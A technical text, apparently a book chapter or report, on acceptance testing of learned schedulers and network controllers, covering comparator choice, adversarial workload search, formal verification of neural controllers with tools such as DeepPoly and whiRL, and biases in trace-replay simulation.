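An acceptance test should compare the candidate with the incumbent controller in its production settings, because the operator has to choose between the two. A textbook version of the incumbent may lack the features that keep it stable. Testers can run the incumbent on recorded workloads before introducing any disturbance, to check that it behaves as it did in service. Khilji and colleagues made a similar check, confirming that their copy of Rossi came within 0.36% of the published results.

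The second comparator should be a retuned version of the incumbent controller, since changing a setting is easier than deploying a neural network. Khilji and colleagues tried eight configurations of the Kubernetes-style autoscaler, with targets from 40% to 70% and with or without the 300-second wait. At a 40% target with the wait, Rossi outperformed the autoscaler both without disturbance and under delay. At targets of 60% or more, the autoscaler outperformed Rossi even under delay. An operator running the cautious 40% setting could therefore accept Rossi and miss a larger saving from raising the target.

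The retuning has to use separate workloads, and the candidate and the incumbent should get similar effort. If engineers spend three months on the candidate and an afternoon on the incumbent, the test partly measures the difference in effort. When testers add other comparators, they should first rank them against one another on ordinary workloads. That would have shown whether the scheduler brought in as a stronger opponent for Decima was in fact stronger.

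The incumbent also has to run on the same hardware and beside the same other work as the candidate. *MorphSched* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes Linux schedulers for particular workloads. The system first measures the default Linux scheduler with the same pair of competing programs, then sets the latency target as a multiple of that result. If the default's 99th-percentile latency is 20 milliseconds and the multiple is 0.8, the new scheduler must reach 16 milliseconds. The system accepts a scheduler only if it stays within the limits for both the foreground program and the background work, so a scheduler can't pass by starving the background work. A relative target can still be too lenient if the default scheduler handles the workload badly.

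Some learned controllers, such as Rossi, keep learning in service, which makes it less clear what to test. Khilji and colleagues found that, without any disturbance, a frozen copy of Rossi incurred a cost of 608.9 units, compared with 204.1 for the learning version. Under delay, the frozen copy lost to the threshold rule by 233.7 units, while the learning version beat it by 965.1. Testers should use whichever version the operator will deploy. To test the learning version, they need to keep the learning program and its starting values fixed and start every run from the same point. The result then covers only the learning that happens within one run.

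### Choosing disturbances and their sizes

The incumbent's records are the best source for the size of a disturbance. Suppose they show that measurements are usually 2 seconds late, with a 95th percentile of 6 seconds and a 99th of 10. Testers could run both controllers with delays of 0, 2, 6, 10 and 20 seconds. They might decide in advance that the candidate must meet its pass limits at the first four delays, and use the 20-second run only to find out where it breaks. Requiring a pass at all four doesn't raise the risk of accepting a bad candidate, for the same reason that requiring it to meet several pass limits doesn't.

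To compare settings fairly, testers can draw one sequence of random delays and scale it, so that a measurement that is 1 second late in the mild test is 5 seconds late in the severe one. If the verdict changes between two settings, the size of the delay is the likely cause. Testers should also record what each controller does during the disturbance. If a comparator takes no action in two thirds of its steps, the test may be faulty.

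A candidate may already have trained on the disturbances in the test. *Fair Comparison of Scheduling Algorithms on Heterogeneous Edge Clusters* (2026) compares six controllers on small clusters that process streams of requests. The scenarios include a gradual rise to peak load and a constant overload, each in a light version and a heavy one designed to exceed what the eight-machine cluster can process. One controller used reinforcement learning and trained separately on every combination of cluster and scenario. As the paper acknowledges, its results show only how it handles an overload it has trained on. It also had only ten training runs per combination, so the results may understate what a learned controller can do. An acceptance test needs some disturbances that the training team has never seen.

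### Searching for damaging workloads

Testers can only plan for disturbances they think of. To find others, they can let a program search for workloads on which the candidate does badly. Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues (2026), in *AdvNet*, built such a search for congestion controllers, the programs that decide how fast a computer sends data into a network. A search of this kind works roughly as follows:

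1. Set limits for every feature of the workload, such as arrival rates and job sizes.
2. Generate some workloads within those limits and run both the candidate and a reference controller on each.
3. Score each workload by how far the candidate falls behind the reference.
4. Change the highest-scoring workloads slightly and repeat.
5. Rerun the best few several times, because the top score may be partly luck.

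The reference controller keeps the search from returning workloads that no controller could handle. Ahmed and colleagues also used the method to compare versions of the same program, as an operator needs to do after each retraining. They found network conditions in which version 1 of BBR, Google's congestion controller, sent data more than five times as fast as version 3.

In *Comparing Task Graph Scheduling Algorithms*, Coleman and Krishnamachari (2024) studied 15 schedulers, none of them learned, that assign dependent tasks to machines of different speeds. Many of the schedulers performed about equally well on 16 standard sets of problems. For each pair, Coleman and Krishnamachari then searched for problems on which the first scheduler was slow relative to the second. Each search began with three to five machines and a chain of three to five tasks. At each step, it changed a task's size,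 a machine's speed or connection, or a dependency between tasks. It kept changes that made the first scheduler slower relative to the second, and sometimes kept one that didn't, to avoid getting stuck.

Each of the 15 schedulers took at least twice as long as some other scheduler on at least one problem that this search found, and ten took at least five times as long. But in nearly every pair, each scheduler beat the other on some problem. A rule that rejected a candidate for losing on any workload would therefore reject almost every candidate, including some much better than the incumbent. Testers should also run the search in the other direction, with the same computing budget, to see how badly the incumbent can lose to the candidate.

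Learned controllers sometimes do better than hand-written ones in searches of this kind. *CCLab* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) trained a program to vary a network's bandwidth in ways that harm a congestion controller. Two learned controllers, Orca and Canopy, lost 12 and 7 percentage points of bandwidth use in their worst cases, while four hand-written ones lost 17 to 30. Altering the controllers' inputs gave a similar result. When a measurement that all the controllers rely on could be wrong by up to 50%, the two learned controllers lost 8 and 3 points, and two hand-written ones lost 15 and 10. With errors of up to 5%, bandwidth use barely changed for three of these four controllers.

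The bandwidth experiments also show how easily a search can miss the worst case. The hand-written controller TCP LP used 85.6% of the bandwidth under random variation, 75.4% under conditions that a search designed to harm it, and only 56.0% under conditions designed to harm Canopy. For four of the six controllers, the most damaging conditions came from a search aimed at another controller. Testers should therefore try the candidate on everything the searches find, including workloads found for the incumbent. Only formal methods can prove that no failure exists, because a search can miss one.

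Damage also needs a careful definition. Chen and colleagues first rewarded the search for lowering a score that combined bandwidth use and delay. Against some controllers, the search reduced bandwidth use but also shortened delays, which might be a reasonable tradeoff. They then required delays to be at least as long as usual, so that lower bandwidth use was a real loss. A search against a scheduler could likewise look for lost throughput only among workloads where latency doesn't improve.

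### Judging whether a workload is realistic

Without limits, a search tends to find absurd workloads. Chen and colleagues' program at first made the bandwidth jump from 1 to 96 megabits per second and back within two steps. They then limited the average change between steps to 48 megabits per second, but that is half the full range, so the bandwidth could still make the same jump about every second step. A limit doesn't make the results realistic unless someone has checked the limit against real records.

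Another approach is to subtract a penalty for sudden changes from the search's score. *Automatic Curriculum Generation for Learning Adaptation in Networking* (2022) describes an earlier search of this kind for video streaming. Like a weighted reward, a penalty still lets the search accept an unrealistic jump if the jump does enough damage.

In a second set of experiments, Coleman and Krishnamachari kept the structure of actual scientific computing jobs and let task sizes and machine speeds vary only within the ranges in recorded runs. In one genetics application, a scheduler that did very well on the standard problems could still take thousands of times as long as a rule that uses only the fastest machine. These cases are harder to dismiss, but a workload can be unrealistic even if every number in it has occurred before. For example, ten services may each have reached their peak last year,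 but never all at the same time.

When a search finds a workload, testers can first check that the system would accept it. Zhou and colleagues searched for weaknesses in AI-written schedulers. They ran sample workloads on the original human-written program and, if it failed, corrected the rules for generating workloads. This removed impossible cases, such as a model too large for any available processor.

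Testers can then search the operator's records for similar days, comparing the individual numbers, how quickly the load changes, and which services are busy together. If the past year contains no similar day, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.8% of days, so such days could still occur about three times a year. That rate may be acceptable if the result is a slow web page, but it may not be if the result is a blocked railway line.

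It also helps to change every number in the workload by a few percent and run it again. If the damage disappears, it depended on a coincidence in the workload that will probably never recur exactly. If it remains in 90 of 100 variations, the candidate has a weakness that many workloads could trigger. Engineers should then look for the cause, which may matter more than the workload. Some of the strange network conditions that Ahmed and colleagues found led them to a Linux bug that could make a connection stop sending data.

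If a workload is realistic, testers can estimate how often it occurs and apply the pass limits. They should save the damaging workloads, as Zhou and colleagues do, and run them on later candidates before starting a new search.

Training on these workloads can also help. Chen and colleagues used it to raise Orca's bandwidth use under hostile conditions from 85.5% to 91.7%, with almost no change under normal ones. But the retrained controller may have new weaknesses, so it needs a new search.

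## What can be proved about a learned controller instead of sampled?

A proof can show that a learned controller meets a requirement for every input in a stated region, which sampling can't do however many tests engineers run. To attempt a proof, they need the network's weights, a requirement they can write as a formula and, with current methods, a fairly small network.

### Pushing a box of inputs through a network

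Abstract interpretation is a way of calculating with whole sets of values instead of single ones. In its simplest form the set is a box, which gives each input a lowest and a highest value. Take a tiny autoscaler with two inputs, utilisation u and queue length q, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. It has two neurons, h₁ and h₂, and one output, y:

h₁ = max(0, u + q − 0.5)

h₂ = max(0, u − q − 0.3)

y = h₁ − h₂ − 0.05

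The controller adds a copy of the service if y is above zero. The operator wants proof that it does so whenever utilisation is between 0.7 and 0.9 and queue length is between 0.2 and 0.3.

1. The sum u + q − 0.5 is lowest at 0.7 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.4 and highest at 0.9 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.7, so h₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.7.
2. The sum u − q − 0.3 is lowest when utilisation is low and the queue is long, so h₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.4.
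3. The output is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.05 = −0.05 and at most 0.7 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.55.

The lower bound is below zero, so the calculation doesn't prove that the controller meets the requirement. The controller does meet it, though. Both neurons are positive throughout the box, so u cancels out and y equals 2q − 0.25, which is never less than 0.15. The bound is too loose because step 3 combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which can't occur together because the lowest h₁ needs a utilisation of 0.7 and the highest h₂ needs 0.9.

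Splitting the box solves the problem here. For utilisation between 0.7 and 0.8, h₁ is at least 0.4 and h₂ is at most 0.3, so y is at least 0.05. For utilisation between 0.8 and 0.9, h₁ is at least 0.5 and h₂ is at most 0.4, so y is again at least 0.05. Together, these bounds prove the requirement. But the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs. Halving every input range of a controller with 30 inputs produces about a billion boxes.

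DeepPoly, a more precise method, also tracks how each neuron depends on earlier ones. In this example it would find that u cancels out, and it would need no splitting.

Engineers can also assume a failure and work backwards to the inputs that would cause it. *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers* (Wu, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) does this for very deep networks. Suppose y were zero or less. Since h₁ is at least 0.4, h₂ would have to be at least 0.35, and since h₂ is at most 0.4, h₁ could be at most 0.45. Then u − q would be at least 0.65 and u + q would be at most 0.95. Subtracting the first from the second gives 2q ≤ 0.3, so the queue length q would be at most 0.15. That is outside the box, so the failure is impossible.

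If the bounds are still too loose, a complete solver can check every combination of active and inactive neurons until it finds a proof or a counterexample. In the worst case the number of combinations doubles with each neuron, so the solver may run out of time. The result can therefore be "proved", "refuted" or "unknown".

### VMware's robustness and monotonicity scores

In 2022, Chakravarthy and colleagues used DeepPoly to compare versions of VMware's data-centre controller. They sampled states from the training data and tried to prove for each one that changing the relevant inputs by up to 5% in either direction would leave the controller's action unchanged. The robustness score is the share of states for which the proof succeeded. Each successful proof covers every change within that range, unlike a test that tries random changes.

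The monotonicity score measures whether the controller responds in the expected direction. An autoscaler, for example, shouldn't remove copies as load rises. Chakravarthy and colleagues took recorded sequences in which chosen inputs only rose, widened each value into a range up to the next value, and calculated bounds on the action for each range. The score is the share of sequences where these bounds moved the right way.

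In their first experiment, four controllers had similar rewards (131.5 to 132.1) and robustness scores (98.0% to 99.0%), but monotonicity ranged from 86.1% to 94.1%. The controller with the highest monotonicity had the second-highest reward and remained the most robust when the input changes grew beyond 5%.

The second experiment compared five controllers trained on different workloads:

| Controller | Reward | Robustness at ±5% | Monotonicity |
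|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132.1 | 98.6% | 87.2% |
| 2 | 123.2 | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| 3 | 134.4 | 96.1% | 83.6% |
| 4 | 127.7 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 5 | 133.8 | 96.1% | 86.3% |

Chakravarthy and colleagues ruled out controllers 2 and 4 because of their low rewards. Controllers 3 and 5 earned the highest rewards but became unstable as the input changes grew, so the researchers preferred controller 1, which ranked third on reward.

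They also suggest combining the reward and the two scores in a weighted sum, which has the same difficulties as a weighted reward. Controller 4 would win with equal weights, but controller 5 would win if reward counted three times as much as each score. An operator could avoid this by setting a pass limit for each score.

The study shows that controllers with nearly equal rewards can behave differently. It does not show that a higher robustness score means fewer failures in operation, because the data came from a simulator and the researchers did not observe the controllers in use. The score also depends partly on sampling. Each proof covers all the inputs around one state, but the states come from the training data, and a new workload may produce others.

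The monotonicity score does not prove that the action never falls, because its definition requires only that the lower or the upper bound rise from one range to the next. If the bounds go from 2–6 to 3–5, the sequence counts as monotone, although the action could have fallen from 6 to 3. The stricter condition in the paper's appendix does prove it, because it requires every action in one range to be at least as high as every action in the range before.

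An operator should not expect a robustness score of 100%. An autoscaler that adds a copy at 70% utilisation has to change its action there, so any sampled state near 70% fails. A low score could mean that the controller is erratic, that many sampled states lie near a sensible threshold, or that DeepPoly's bounds were too loose.

### From one decision to a sequence

A controller can make every decision from a safe state and still end in an unsafe one. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that hasn't reached an obstacle but is already going too fast to stop. A proof about only the next decision would not reveal the crash.

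Model checking extends the proof to sequences of decisions. Engineers specify the possible states, the starting states, a transition rule that defines which states can follow each state and action, and the property to prove. A program looks for a path from a starting state to a violation. A neural network's inputs can take infinitely many values, so the program can't list every path. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses bounded model checking, which considers only paths of up to k steps. The method joins k copies of the controller's network into one network. The transition rule ties each copy's inputs to the inputs and output of the copy before it, and a solver searches the whole chain for a violation.

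Suppose the small autoscaler has four copies running at a utilisation between 0.7 and 0.9, and it adds a fifth. Spreading the same work over five copies lowers utilisation to between 0.56 and 0.72. If changes in load can move this by up to 0.05 before the next decision, the second network in the chain has to cover every value from 0.51 to 0.77. This range is wider than the original one, and it tends to keep widening at later steps.

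Longer chains also take far more computation to verify. A 20-neuron network has about a million combinations of active and inactive neurons, while a chain of three copies has about 10¹⁸. Solvers can rule out most combinations without checking each one, but engineers still usually start with a small chain length k and raise it until the solver runs out of time.

The transition rule has to allow everything that can happen in service. If it also allows things that can't happen, the solver may return an impossible counterexample, which engineers can examine and dismiss. If it leaves out something that does happen, such as a late measurement, the solver may report that a requirement is proved when the controller will break it in service.

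### What whiRL proved and refuted

Eliyahu and colleagues built these methods into a tool called whiRL and applied it to three learned controllers. Aurora sets the rate at which a computer sends data, Pensieve chooses the quality of each few-second chunk of a streamed video, and DeepRM is the cluster scheduler that Khilji and colleagues later tested under disturbances.

| Controller | Requirement | Result |
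|---|---|---|
| Aurora | In excellent conditions, don't stay at the same rate forever | No violation in up to 10 steps |
| Aurora | In excellent conditions, eventually send faster | Refuted with 2 steps |
| Aurora | After heavy packet loss, send more slowly | Refuted with 1 step |
| Aurora | Under lasting heavy loss, eventually send more slowly | No violation in up to 8 steps |
| Pensieve | When downloads are fast, eventually leave the lowest quality | Refuted for 2 to 8 steps |
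| Pensieve | When downloads are slow, don't keep choosing higher quality | No violation in 2 to 8 steps |
| DeepRM | When the cluster is full, don't start a job | Refuted with 1 step |

In the DeepRM counterexample, running jobs are using 100% of the processors and memory, and five small jobs are waiting. The only sensible action is to wait, but the network chooses to start a job. It makes the same mistake when the five waiting jobs each need the entire cluster. The harm depends on the surrounding software. If that software treats an impossible choice as "wait", the mistake costs nothing. If it asks the network again with the same inputs, the network will give the same answer every time and the scheduler will hang until something else changes. (DeepRM also had to meet two requirements about starting jobs when there was room, but the paper contradicts itself about which one held.)

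A proof of "no violation in up to 8 steps" does not rule out a violation on the ninth. For Aurora's fourth requirement, the solver took seconds to check up to three steps and hours to check seven or eight, and it did not finish checking nine within a day.

Eliyahu and colleagues warn against treating the refutations as findings about the published systems. They replaced Aurora's activation functions with ones the solver could handle and retrained it. They also trained versions of Pensieve and DeepRM that always take the highest-scoring action instead of choosing at random. A proof about a simplified version doesn't carry over to the original, so an operator who relies on the proof has to deploy the simplified version.

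They also used the requirements as an acceptance test during training. Aurora met two of its four requirements after the first of seven training rounds and never met the other two. Whatever Pensieve learned, it also learned early. The researchers suspect that the rewards penalized some mistakes heavily and others hardly at all. If so, more training with the same reward would not have helped.

### A scheduler that users can mislead

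Some requirements concern how people respond to the scheduler. If users can get their jobs started sooner by exaggerating how much work those jobs contain, many will, and everyone's estimates become useless. A scheduler that removes this incentive is strategy-proof. First come, first served has this property by design, but a learned scheduler may not.

Wu and colleagues checked the property for Decima, the learned scheduler for jobs with dependent stages. They started from situations in which Decima had picked one job, and let the owner of another job overstate its task numbers and total duration by up to 20 times. They tried to prove that no such exaggeration would get that owner's job picked next. They succeeded in most of the 298 cases, but in about 20 they found an exaggeration that worked. They had deliberately chosen situations in which the two leading jobs had similar scores, so these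 figures aren't a failure rate.

Decima was much harder to analyse than whiRL's examples. It passes information along the links between stages, and unrolling this produces a network 140 layers deep. The computed bounds can become exponentially looser with depth. In situations with five jobs, computing forward bounds and then running a complete solver settled 26 of 66 cases within an hour each. Repeating forward and backward passes before running the solver raised this to 49.

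### Whole input ranges in larger networks

Many earlier proofs covered small changes around a few chosen inputs. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the starting input vary over most or all of its range. Its tool, diffRL, compares two copies of the same network, one with input x and the other with x + s, where s is a small change. One requirement for Pensieve was that a slight rise in measured download speed must not lower video quality by three or more of its six levels. The tool turns this requirement into six questions, one for each forbidden pair of choices, and gives each solver ten minutes per question.

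The verification covered two versions of Pensieve, with 27,142 and 103,174 parameters. The two earned almost the same reward, but the smaller one produced about 45% fewer "unknown" results. A team that wants proofs therefore has a reason to train the smallest network that performs well. Further training also changed some answers from "safe" to "unsafe", so a proof about a network can't be reused after the network is trained again.

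Proofs over large regions can expose failures that random sampling would be unlikely to find. One controller in the study divides up to 30 units of radio capacity among groups of mobile users. In a lightly loaded network, it allocated 3 units to a group, but changing inputs on a 0-to-1 scale by at most 0.001 raised that allocation to 29.

For a version of Aurora with nine inputs, all three solvers proved all three requirements over the middle 70% of each input's range. That region contains only about 4% of the possible input combinations, because 0.7⁹ is about 0.04. Over the full ranges, one solver found violations of every requirement and the other two ran out of time. If real inputs cluster in the middle, the region could still cover much of the actual traffic, but only operating records can show whether they do.

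Zangooei and colleagues suggest using the same approach to compare a learned policy with a safe baseline and find inputs for which the two act very differently. They didn't test this, but it would suit a team that retrains often, because reviewers could examine the situations where a new version differs most from the old one, even if those situations never arose in the test runs.

### Proofs without a time limit

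Bounded model checking covers only k steps, but engineers can sometimes prove a property for all time by finding a set of states that the system never leaves. Suppose at most ten jobs arrive per step, and engineers prove that the controller completes ten jobs per step whenever 50 or more are waiting. A queue of 50 to 60 jobs can't grow, and a queue of 49 or fewer can reach at most 59. So a queue that starts at 60 or below never exceeds 60, however long the system runs.

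Kresse and colleagues look for such sets automatically. Starting from a group of boxes, their method calculates every state the system could reach after each step. If the states reachable after one step all lie within those reachable at the step before, and none is unsafe, the proof holds without a time limit.

If the method finds a possible failure, it works backwards to a step where a different action would still have avoided it, and changes the controller's action only in the affected situations. Kresse and colleagues prove that the repair procedure always ends, although the result may be "unknown". It repaired unsafe controllers in simulated cruise control, docking and car-driving tasks.

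Applying this to a scheduler would take considerable work. The tasks had known equations of motion, whereas a scheduler's model needs limits on how many jobs can arrive and how long they can take. The method also requires a controller that divides its inputs into a finite number of cells and takes one fixed action in each. Repairing a scheduler could make it safe but slow, so the repaired version would have to go through the throughput and latency tests again.

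### Training towards a proof

A verifier can guide training as well as judge the result. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) does this with Orca, a learned congestion controller that takes the data limit suggested by a hand-written rule and multiplies it by between a quarter and four. One requirement in the paper is that the controller must not raise the limit when queueing delays are long. At each training step, the verifier calculates the range of outputs the network could produce under those conditions and measures how far that range extends beyond what the requirement allows. The reward depends partly on this distance.

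Measuring how far a network's outputs can go beyond the permitted range gives training much more information than a pass or fail result. If permitted outputs are zero or below, a network with outputs from −0.4 to 0.2 fails, and so does an improved one with outputs from −0.4 to 0.1. But the distance falls from 0.2 to 0.1, so training can reward the improvement.

Yang and colleagues report 95th-percentile queueing delays up to 78% shorter than Orca's, with similar use of bandwidth. They later renamed the method Canopy, and it produced the Canopy controller in the search by Chen and colleagues. The distance is only one term in the reward, so training can still worsen it to improve average performance. Yang and colleagues' proofs cover large parts of the input space but not all of it, so a controller trained this way still needs a final check.

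### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the requirement as written. In whiRL's experiments, the definition of "excellent conditions" included a latency within 1% of the lowest seen so far. A proof for that range doesn't cover a latency 2% above the lowest, and Eliyahu and colleagues admit that they chose such numbers fairly arbitrarily. A controller can also meet a requirement and still be useless. Zangooei and colleagues point out that a network with the same output for every input is perfectly robust and monotone. Proofs therefore have to be combined with tests of throughput and latency, just as a limit on deadlocks has to be combined with one on throughput.

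For many goals, nobody has a formula to prove. An operator can precisely specify "never start a job on a full cluster" but not "dispatch trains sensibly after a storm." Bensalem and colleagues add that requirements can conflict, for example when making a network more robust makes it less accurate.

They doubt that existing methods can provide provable guarantees for safety-critical systems with learned parts, and they favour statistical guarantees instead. One reason they give is that modern networks can have millions or billions of neurons. This matters less for schedulers, which often use small networks. Eliyahu and colleagues list systems ranging from DeepRM, with about 20 neurons, to a database optimiser with about 1,500. Their other main argument, that the environment is open and changing, applies fully to railways and data centres.

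An operator also has to decide in advance how to treat a result of "unknown". Counting it as a failure is cautious but can reject a sound controller because the solver was slow or the bounds were loose, as in the two-neuron example. Counting it as a pass would favour networks too large to analyse. A sensible compromise is to allow more computing time, split the region, and test whatever remains unsettled by sampling, which supports a weaker conclusion. Bensalem and colleagues recommend attempting a proof only after a search has found no more errors, since finding one failure usually takes less computation than proving there are none.

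### Why "every job eventually runs" is harder

A safety property states that something bad never happens, so a single bad state disproves it. A liveness property, such as "every job eventually runs", states that something good will happen at some point. No finite record can disprove a liveness property, because a job that has waited a year might still run.

A bound on queue length doesn't settle it either, because one job can starve in a short queue.

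Model checkers can disprove liveness, the property that every waiting job eventually runs, by finding a loop in which the system returns to an earlier state and a job still hasn't run. If the controller always acts the same way in the same state, the system can repeat this loop forever. But many schedulers record each job's age, so a state with a waiting job never repeats exactly. Pensieve has a similar problem because its inputs include the number of video chunks remaining. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore replaced "eventually" with "within k steps" for Pensieve.

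That makes the question finite but not necessarily manageable. A scheduler that makes 100 decisions a second makes 360,000 in an hour, so proving that no job waits longer than an hour would require a chain of 360,000 networks. The longest chain in whiRL's experiments contained ten networks. For now, an operator who needs this guarantee would do better to add a hand-written rule that serves the oldest job once it has waited too long, and prove the property for that rule.

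## How far can simulators and recorded data be trusted?

Most of the tests described so far run in a simulator, and even a statistically sound test can give the wrong answer if the simulator is wrong. Scheduler simulators often get their workload from trace replay, which feeds the candidate real jobs at the times they originally arrived. *CQTwin* (2026) describes a trace-replay tool for supercomputers. The user picks a historical trace and a scheduling policy, and the tool replays the workload and reports each job's wait, the machine's utilisation and measures of fairness. Users can run several policies on the same workload and attribute differences in the results to the policies.

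That attribution is correct only if the trace would have been the same under every policy. Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022), in *CausalSim*, call this the exogenous trace assumption. For a job scheduler, it covers both arrival times and run times. It holds, for example, if sensors send a reading every minute regardless of what happens to the previous one, and each reading runs alone on one of several identical machines.

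### Jobs that ran fast because the incumbent kept them apart

Suppose a cluster has two machines, each with room for two jobs. Four memory-heavy jobs arrive at once, and the incumbent runs only one such job per machine at a time. Each job takes 10 minutes, so two finish after 10 minutes and two after 20, for a mean completion time of 15 minutes. The trace shows a run time of 10 minutes for every job.

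The candidate starts all four jobs immediately, two on each machine. In the replay, each job still runs for its recorded 10 minutes, so the mean falls to 10 minutes and the candidate looks a third faster. On the real machines, the two jobs on each machine compete for memory and each take 22 minutes, so the true mean is almost 50% higher than the incumbent's. Replaying more traces would not reveal the mistake, because all their run times were recorded under the incumbent.

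Whether the mistake changes the verdict depends on how much the jobs slow one another down. In this example, the candidate is better as long as jobs that share a machine take less than 15 minutes. In *Eva* (2025), a study of scheduling on rented cloud machines, jobs took 5% to 16% longer under schedulers that pack several tasks onto one machine than under a scheduler that doesn't. With a 16% slowdown, the candidate's jobs would take 11.6 minutes. It should still pass, but its improvement would be about 23% instead of 33%.

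Run times can depend on placement even when jobs don't share a machine. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that two servers running the same language model are not equivalent if one still holds the earlier part of a conversation in memory. That server can skip work the other has to do. The recorded time then depends on whether the incumbent sent the request back to the server holding the conversation.

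### Users who react to the scheduler

Arrivals can depend on the controller too. Suppose a trace contains 1,100 requests a second, of which 100 are retries from clients whose first attempt timed out under the incumbent controller. A candidate that answers every request in time would receive only 1,000 requests a second, but the replay makes it handle 1,100. A slower candidate would cause more retries than the trace contains. Replay therefore makes the gap between good and bad controllers look smaller than it is.

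Users also respond to how quickly their jobs finish. In *Using Site-Level Modeling to Evaluate the Performance of Parallel System Schedulers*, Shmueli and Feitelson examined logs from large shared computers and found that users often wait for one job to finish before they submit the next. Suppose 100 users each submit a job, wait for the result, and think for 10 minutes before submitting another. If a job takes 20 minutes to come back, each user submits two an hour, or 200 in total. If a candidate scheduler returns results in 10 minutes, each user submits three, and the cluster does 50% more work. A replay of the recorded log would still supply 200 jobs an hour. Shmueli and Feitelson warn that errors from ignoring such feedback may reach hundreds of percent.

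Testers often raise the load by moving recorded arrivals closer together, but a job may then arrive before the result its owner was waiting for. Shmueli and Feitelson instead replace the list of arrivals with simulated users. Each user submits a batch of jobs, waits for the last one to finish, thinks for up to 20 minutes and submits another batch. Batch sizes and thinking times come from real logs.

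This change can reverse the result of an acceptance test. In *On Simulation and Design of Parallel-Systems Schedulers*, Shmueli and Feitelson tested a scheduler that favours jobs whose owners are probably still waiting at their screens. Their simulated users got up to 50% more done with it than with EASY, a standard scheduler, although the average response time was 27% longer. A test based on response time would have rejected it. But the 50% gain is not a reliable prediction for a modern cluster, because the user model came from logs of 1995 to 2003 and the scheduler exploits the habits built into that model.

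Adaptive Computing's *User Feedback Loops*, a page in the manual for the Maui scheduler, reports that real systems almost always outperform simulations of them because users adapt their jobs to the current state of the queue, but it gives no figures. If the claim is right, a replay tends to underestimate both controllers, which biases the comparison only if users adapt better to one than to the other.

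### Correcting a trace for the controller that produced it

Alomar and colleagues try to remove the incumbent's influence from the trace. They treat each recorded value m, such as a run time, as the joint result of the controller's action a and a hidden condition u:

m = F(a, u)

The hidden condition u might be the true size of a job, which no log contains. If testers can estimate u, they can calculate what would have happened under a different action.

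Testers can estimate how long a recorded job would have taken on a different server if they have records from several controllers that the operator assigned at random. Suppose one controller sends all its jobs to server A, where they take 30 seconds on average, and another sends all its jobs to server B, where they take 10. Random assignment gave both servers the same mix of job sizes, so A must take three times as long to do the same work. A job that took 12 seconds on B would therefore have taken 36 on A.

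CausalSim does the same with neural networks for cases with many actions and unknown formulas. One network estimates the hidden condition. A second uses this estimate to predict which controller was running, and training continues until its predictions are no better than chance, because under random assignment the hidden conditions are unrelated to the controller. A third network predicts the result of a different action.

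Alomar and colleagues tested the method on more than 230,000 sessions of a public video-streaming experiment, in which the service had assigned one of five algorithms to each viewer at random. They left out one algorithm's records and predicted its results from the others. They also simulated a load balancer with eight servers of different speeds. The errors were:

| Predicted quantity | CausalSim | Ordinary supervised learning | Plain replay |
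|---|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time spent stalled (range) | 2–28% | 29–187% | 49–68% |
| Job processing time (median) | 24.4% | 124.3% | not applicable |
| Job latency (median) | 27.0% | 467.8% | not applicable |

A live trial showed that the bias can reverse a decision. Alomar and colleagues used CausalSim to retune one streaming algorithm. Plain replay predicted that the retuned version would stall 34% more than a rival, whereas CausalSim predicted that the rival would stall 58% more. With real viewers, the rival stalled 43% more.

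These errors are still too large for many acceptance tests. A method that can be wrong by 28% can't show that a candidate loses less than 1% of throughput, and CausalSim ranked two algorithms with similar results in the wrong order. An operator who has run only one controller also lacks the randomised records.

The controller's actions must also not affect the hidden conditions. Alomar and colleagues suggest job scheduling as an application and list interference from other jobs on the same machine as a possible hidden condition. But if the candidate chooses which jobs share a machine, as in the two-machine example, it changes that interference. Testers would then have to treat a job's neighbours as part of the action, which greatly increases the number of possible actions.

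Later studies address related problems outside scheduling. *Counterfactual simulations for large scale systems with burnout variables* (2025) recalculates past advertising auctions under new rules. This works if the records include everything that affects an auction, but the paper notes that a prediction model trained under the old rules can bias the result. *ProCause* (2025) deals with systems that recommend when to intervene in a business process. It uses a generative model to fill in unobserved outcomes, and notes that a poor model can make the evaluation misleading.

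*CTE-Bench* (2026) tests how well models predict a software service's responses after a change to its code. Replaying the unchanged service gives the right answer for 75.7% of calls, but for none of the calls the change affects, since those are by definition the calls whose answers differ. A replay can therefore look accurate overall while missing everything the test is meant to measure. Four models also scored 28 to 37 percentage points lower on the affected calls when they weren't given the correct answers to earlier calls. Simulating an untried candidate presents the same difficulty, because the candidate has no real history to supply those answers.

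### Fixed-arrival replay

Jarmak sets out a procedure for replay in systems that share programming tasks among AI coding agents. It accepts that the arrivals stay fixed and tries to prevent other mistakes:

1. Export the trace with everything that limited the incumbent's choices, such as cancellations, incompatible machines and work already in progress.
2. Run the replay program on small cases whose best schedule is known.
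3. Choose the objective, the improvement required for acceptance and a starvation limit for each class of job before looking at any results.
4. Replay the candidate and several cheap rules on the same arrivals.
5. Report the results for each class, and show which resources the gains come from.
6. Repeat the comparison on a later period that nobody used to develop the candidate.

For the second step, suppose three jobs of 1, 2 and 6 minutes arrive together at one machine. Running the shortest job first completes them after 1, 3 and 9 minutes. The mean completion time is 4.33 minutes, the lowest mean of any order. If the replay program reports a different figure for this schedule, it has a bug.

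Testers also have to decide which jobs are running when the replay begins. If half of all jobs last one hour and half last nine, 90% of the jobs running at a random moment are nine-hour ones, so a cluster filled with an ordinary sample of jobs would empty too quickly. *A Kubernetes Scheduler Plugin for Cluster-Wide Placement Optimisation* (2026) avoids this by drawing the initial jobs with probability proportional to their length.

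Jarmak replayed eleven weeks of tasks from one such system. A scheduling rule that weighed four features of each task performed within 0.1% of one that only grouped tasks by priority, so there was no reason to deploy the more complicated rule. Almost all the differences between policies appeared in one pool of agents that was regularly short of capacity. A large gain in a pool with spare capacity would have suggested an error in the replay, because few tasks have to wait there.

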